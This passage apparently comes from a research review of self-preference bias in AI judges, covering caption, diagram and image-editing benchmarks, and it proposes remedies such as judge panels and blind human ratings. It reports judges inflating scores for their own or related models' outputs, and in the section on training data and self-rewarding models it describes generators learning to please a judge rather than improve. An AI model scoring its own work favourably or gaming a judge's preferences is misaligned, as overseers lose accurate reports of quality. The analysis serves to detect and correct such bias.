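Human-written references might be expected to reduce favour by giving the judge an outside standard. They lowered some self-scores and raised others. Molmo had one of the highest self-scores with references and the lowest of all 12 without them, so the order of the models depends heavily on the set-up. The fact that every self-score was positive is more robust. If positive and negative values were equally likely and independent, 12 positive ones would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tries. (They are not fully independent, because all the rows share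 the same judges.)

### What a self-score measures

A self-score of 3 doesn't mean that the judge adds three points. It describes how far the judge's opinion of its own captions is from the other judges' opinions, relative to how much the judges disagree. In a row of $n$ values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, no value can exceed

$$\sqrt{n-1}$$

which for 12 judges is about 3.32. Suppose that, after the first standardisation, 11 judges give a generator's captions exactly 0 and the generator's own judge gives them 0.01. The self-score is then 3.32. It would also be 3.32 if the own judge gave them 2. Now suppose the other judges disagree, with five giving 0, one giving 0.5 and five giving 1, while the own judge gives 1.5. That judge is a full point above the average of the others, but its self-score is only 1.72.

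The squares of the values in a row add up to 12. InternVL's self-score of 3.02 accounts for 9.1 of that, so about three quarters of the disagreement over InternVL's captions came from its own rating. That rating was very high compared with the other judges' ratings, but the difference could still be small in points.

Qwen's low self-score has more to do with another judge, LLaVA-1.5. With references, LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so much lower than the other judges did that its z-score was −3.25. The squared z-scores in that row add up to 12, and this one accounts for 10.6 of it, so no other z-score in the row could be higher than 1, however much Qwen favoured itself. When Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-score rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

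The raw scores show the size of the difference more clearly. Gemini gave its own captions an average of 0.80, compared with about 0.76 for all captions. Its self-score of 2.64 therefore corresponds to a lead of about four points out of 100, and its captions may have deserved some of that lead.

Differences in judging skill could also produce positive self-scores without any favouritism. Suppose strong models judge captions accurately, while weak models give scores that have little to do with quality. A strong model's captions then get high values from strong judges, including itself, and middling values from weak ones, so the value it gives itself is above the average. A weak model's captions get low values from strong judges and middling values from weak ones, including itself, so the value it gives itself is also above the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, Qwen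 and InternVL agreed with human ratings of other captions about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.56, yet InternVL's self-score without references was almost three times as high as those of the other two. Human ratings of the 54,000 captions would help show how much of each self-score is deserved.

The paper's examples suggest that shared mistakes, a possible cause of self-preference with text, also contribute to it with images. Gemini described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there, then gave this caption a perfect score. Most other judges scored it below their own averages. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its caption 0.94, and LLaVA-1.5 gave its own caption a similarly high score after mistaking rice crispy balls for marshmallows. Each model may have misread the photograph in the same way when writing the caption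 and when judging it.

### Families that are hard to define

Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use language models from the Qwen series. Nine of the 12 values they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. The count doesn't reflect the size of the values, but it suggests that a shared language model can affect how models rate one another, even when different organisations built the rest of each model.

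LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors. Without references, its values were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision, slightly above the 1.26 for its own captions. LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data from LLaVA-1.5 and the component that connects that model's vision and language parts. LLaVA-OneVision's training data included captions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other's captions, though they come from different companies with no publicly known connection. Similar training data or similar criteria for a good caption could explain this. Knowing who developed each model is therefore not a reliable way to predict which judges might favour which generators.

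### Two judges and an unknown severity

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EduIllustrate*, had language models explain school science and mathematics problems with text and diagrams. The models wrote code for the diagrams, and the judge saw the rendered pictures. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the judge and the winner, so the researchers had GPT-5 score the explanations for 20 of the problems as well:

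| Generator | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 minus Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |

GPT-5's explanations ranked first when GPT-5 was the judge and last when Gemini was. Bi and colleagues conclude that both judges favour their own explanations, GPT-5 by 20.6 points and Gemini by 9.2.

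That comparison assumes that the two judges are equally severe. If GPT-5 is more lenient than Gemini by $d$ points on everyone's work, then in the additive model

$$f_{\text{Gemini}} = 9.2 + d \qquad f_{\text{GPT-5}} = 20.6 - d$$

The two self-preferences sum to 29.8 points whatever $d$ is, but the scores that the two models gave themselves and each other don't determine how to divide that sum. The other three generators' outputs provide an estimate of $d$, since neither judge produced them. GPT-5 scored these outputs 4.7 points higher than Gemini did on average, and using that value for $d$ gives self-preferences of 13.9 points for Gemini and 15.9 for GPT-5. This estimate is shaky because the gap between the judges' scores varies by generator. Using Kimi alone gives 6.8 for Gemini and 23.0 for GPT-5, while using Claude alone gives 18.6 and 11.2, which makes Gemini the more biased judge.

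GPT-5 also used a narrower range, with scores for the three neutral generators spanning 6 points, compared with almost 18 for Gemini. Gemini gave GPT-5's explanations 61.2. A straight line fitted to the three pairs of neutral scores predicts that GPT-5 would give them about 72, but it gave them 81.8. GPT-5 gave Gemini's explanations 79.6, which corresponds to about 83 on Gemini's scale, but Gemini gave them 88.8. Both judges still appear to favour themselves, though the amounts aren't directly comparable because the scales differ, and three points are very few for fitting a line.

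The choice of judge also affects other comparisons. Gemini leads Kimi by 7.6 points when Gemini is the judge, but by only 0.8 points when the judge is GPT-5, which is related to neither model. GPT-5's narrower range of scores would by itself shrink a 7.6-point lead to about 2.5 points.

Twenty experts in the subjects or in education rated 30 of the benchmark's explanations. The automatic scores had rank correlations with their ratings of 0.89 for logical coherence and 0.83 for whether the diagrams fit the problem, but only 0.39 for layout. Even with the high correlations, the judge could still favour one generator out of ten. Averaging the human ratings separately for each generator would test for this better.

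Four of the benchmark's eight axes cover only the text. The 29.8-point gap between the judges may come mostly from those axes, from the diagrams or from both, so it can't be taken as a measure of self-preference for pictures.

### Judges of generated pictures

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, tested judges on pictures without any generated text. They started with 40 photographs taken from a car on clear days and used four image generators and two rule-based programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted or rejected each result based on whether the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

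Gemini accepted fewer of the images from Google's own generator than the three judges did on average. For rain, it accepted 65%, compared with 87% overall. The researchers see no sign of favour and suggest that Gemini may even be self-critical. The results for the other editors point to a simpler explanation:

| Editor | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by GPT-4o and Claude | Difference, in points |
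|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 85.0% | 99.7% | −14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 98.1% | −23.7 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 62.5% | 97.5% | −35.0 |
| Flux Kontext | 38.1% | 74.8% | −36.7 |
| imgaug (rule-based) | 1.3% | 38.9% | −37.6 |
| albumentations (rule-based) | 1.3% | 35.6% | −34.3 |

Gemini was stricter than the other judges with every editor, and the gap was second-smallest for images from Google, its own company. Differences in percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, but log-odds give a similar result. Gemini's log-odds of accepting an image were 2.9 lower than the other judges' for Google's images and 3.3 lower on average for the rest. After allowing for Gemini's general strictness, there is no clear sign that it favoured Google's images or judged them more harshly.

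The result for GPT-4o is less informative. According to one set of figures, it accepted about 86% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, almost the same as the average for all three judges. But GPT-4o and Claude reportedly averaged 97.5% on those images, which would require GPT-4o to have accepted at least 95%, so the two figures can't both be right. If the higher one is correct, both judges accepted nearly everything, and favouritism could hardly have raised GPT-4o's rate.

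*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides another indirect test of self-preference. Ten editors were compared using GPT-4V as the judge, then scored again with Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen-image, an editor from the same developer as the second judge, came first both times, with an average rank of 2.30 under GPT-4V and 2.35 under Qwen3-VL-8B.

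Average ranks understate the judge's influence because only six of the 16 axes for single edits, including counting and object removal, use a judge. On these six, with the original wording of the instructions, Qwen-image's average score fell from 82.4 to 80.3 when Qwen3-VL replaced GPT-4V, while the other nine editors gained 2.4 points on average. This is the opposite of what we would expect from family preference, but it could also be a side effect of judging errors, since random mistakes lower high scores and raise low ones, and the second-best editor's score also fell slightly.

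The judges in this benchmark answered closed questions, such as how many cats are on a shoe rack. A judge that prefers the look of images from its own model family has little opportunity to show that preference when counting. The result is therefore encouraging for checklists, but it is weak evidence about open-ended axes such as aesthetics.

For the multi-reference benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, described at the start, the calculation used for EduIllustrate gives a sum of 1.5 points for Google's and OpenAI's judges, compared with 29.8 for EduIllustrate's illustrated explanations. The tasks, judges and rubrics all differ, but the gap is consistent with self-preference being weaker for pictures than for text.

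### Why pictures may be different

Koyama and colleagues expect the preference for likely text, described above, to extend to captions, although they didn't measure it. A vision-language model can compute the probability of each token in a caption, given the photograph, and it will usually assign high probability to its own captions.

The explanation from likelihood doesn't carry over directly to generated pictures, because most judges take images only as input. They compute probabilities for the words of their reply, not for the pixels of the image. Outsiders also can't assume that a Gemini judge is the same network as the image generator that Google sells under a related name. Some models that treat pictures as sequences of tokens could in principle compute a probability for an image, but their judgments wouldn't necessarily depend on it.

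Self-preference also depends on the form in which the judge sees the output. If the judge reads the code for a web page, the probability it assigns to that code can affect its score. If it sees only a screenshot, the wording on the page can still have this effect, but the code can't.

A judge could favour a generator's images for other reasons. The two may have learned from the same images, or the generator's developer may have used the judge to select training data. In Pico-Banana-400K, for instance, Gemini scored the edits that other models are meant to learn from. An editor trained on that dataset would pick up some of Gemini's preferences even if another company built it, and Gemini might later score its edits too highly. This bias is closer to reward hacking than to self-recognition, and checking whether the judge and generator share a developer would not reveal it.

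A direct test of self-preference would need pictures from several generators, judges from the same companies and human ratings of the same pictures. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains much of this material. It has 1,000 pairs with expert preferences for each of four tasks, including image generation and image editing, and the outputs come from 23 models and agents. Researchers could take the pairs in which people preferred another company's image to one from the judge's own company, count how often the judge makes the opposite choice, and use judges from other companies as a baseline. However, the benchmark keeps only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed. This removes many pairs in which the two images are almost equally good, where a slight bias is most likely to change a judge's choice.

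### Models that reward their own images

Self-preference would be most direct in a unified model, which both generates images and answers questions about them. Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, trained such models on their own judgments. The understanding part, which stays fixed during this training, scores each image's overall layout and individual regions. The generating part learns to keep regions with positive scores and change those with negative ones.

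On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and attributes, the unified model Bagel improved from 84.5 to 88.4 when trained with its own scores as rewards. Training with rewards from Qwen2.5-VL instead gave 87.5 with the 7B version and 88.0 with the 32B version. The final evaluator was also a Qwen2.5-VL model, so any family advantage should have helped the outside rewards. Bagel's scores also correlated more strongly with the evaluator's (0.58) than the outside scorer's did (0.43). Self-judgment was therefore at least as useful as an outside judge in this case.

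Bagel may still favour its own images. All the images in training came from Bagel, so a bias that raised every score equally would not change which image scored highest. A method that subtracts the group's average score, such as GRPO, would remove that bias completely. In SRUM, zero separates what to keep from what to change, so the same bias could leave some flaws uncorrected, but it wouldn't reward one flaw over another.

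A greater risk is that the judge and the generator make the same mistakes. In one of the paper's failure cases, an apple, a banana and a watermelon are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to draw the fruit that corresponds to 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The answer is a watermelon, but the model got the sum wrong and drew an apple. A judge that makes the same arithmetic mistake will approve the apple, so self-rewarding will not correct the error.

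Bagel also improved on all six axes when scored with older metrics that don't rely on a large vision-language judge. The average gain was 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 overall from the Qwen evaluator. Jin, Niu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the older metrics handling complex prompts poorly. Alternatively, the training may have partly taught Bagel to produce images that vision-language models rate highly. People's ratings of images from before and after training could distinguish these explanations.

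### Remedies

Hiding the generator's name, including in visible watermarks, removes only the labelling effect. The judges in the caption study never saw a name and still had positive self-scores, so anonymity alone is unlikely to remove self-preference.

Using a judge from another family removes the most obvious conflict. The evaluator should check which language model the judge uses and where its training data came from, as well as its brand. An unrelated judge can still be unfair, as LLaVA-1.5's low scores for Qwen's captions suggest. When a leaderboard includes generators from every major developer, every leading commercial judge is related to at least one of them.

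A common compromise is to use several judges and exclude each one's scores for its own company's outputs. This can introduce a new error if some judges are stricter than others. In the weather study, the three judges together accepted 94.8% of Qwen's images and 90.2% of Google's. Excluding Gemini's verdicts on Google's images would raise Google's rate to 98.1%, ahead of Qwen's, only because Gemini was the strictest judge. When only GPT-4o and Claude judge both generators, Qwen stays ahead, 99.7% to 98.1%. Ruck and colleagues report that excluding same-company pairs didn't change the order of the editors, but an evaluator who does this needs to correct for differences in strictness first or compare two generators only on judges that scored both.

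#### Panels

Averaging scores over a panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If five judges count equally and each adds 0.5 points to its own output, each member's output gains 0.1 points over outputs from models outside the panel. The median works better when only one judge is biased. If three equally severe judges give an image 7.5, 7 and 7, and the 7.5 comes from the judge related to the image's generator, the mean is 7.17 but the median is 7. Neither the mean nor the median helps against a preference that most of the panel shares.

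Koyama and colleagues built a panel called Pomms, a weighted combination of judges with weights learned from about 26,000 captions with human ratings. The version they chose has five members. The table compares each member's self-score with the value that the panel gave to the same model's captions, without references:

| Captions from | Self-score | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
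| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |

The panel was much less extreme, partly because an average of several judges tends to be close to the average of all of them. The researchers also chose this version because its overall self-score was closest to zero, at 0.15, so a new set of captions might give a less favourable result. Adding judges didn't always help. A panel of just GPT-4o and InternVL had a self-score of 1.31, higher than GPT-4o's alone.

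The five-member panel was about as accurate as GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.564 on one dataset, compared with 0.561 for GPT-4o, and 0.590 on another, compared with 0.615. An evaluator who uses the panel pays for five judges instead of one, mainly to reduce bias.

#### Human checks

To check whether a judge's higher score for its own family is deserved, the evaluator can have people rate a sample of outputs without knowing where they came from, then calculate

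$$\hat{f} = (\bar{x} - \bar{h})_{\text{related}} - (\bar{x} - \bar{h})_{\text{unrelated}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the judge's average score and $\bar{h}$ the average human score for the same outputs. Severity cancels because it affects both groups equally. Range compression doesn't, so the two groups should have similar human scores.

A few hundred images are enough to detect or rule out a large bias. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, 200 images in each group give a standard error of 0.15 for the difference between the group means. That is small enough to detect a bias of half a point, but not one of a tenth of a point. Two generators separated by a tenth of a point would therefore need many more ratings or have to be ranked as tied.
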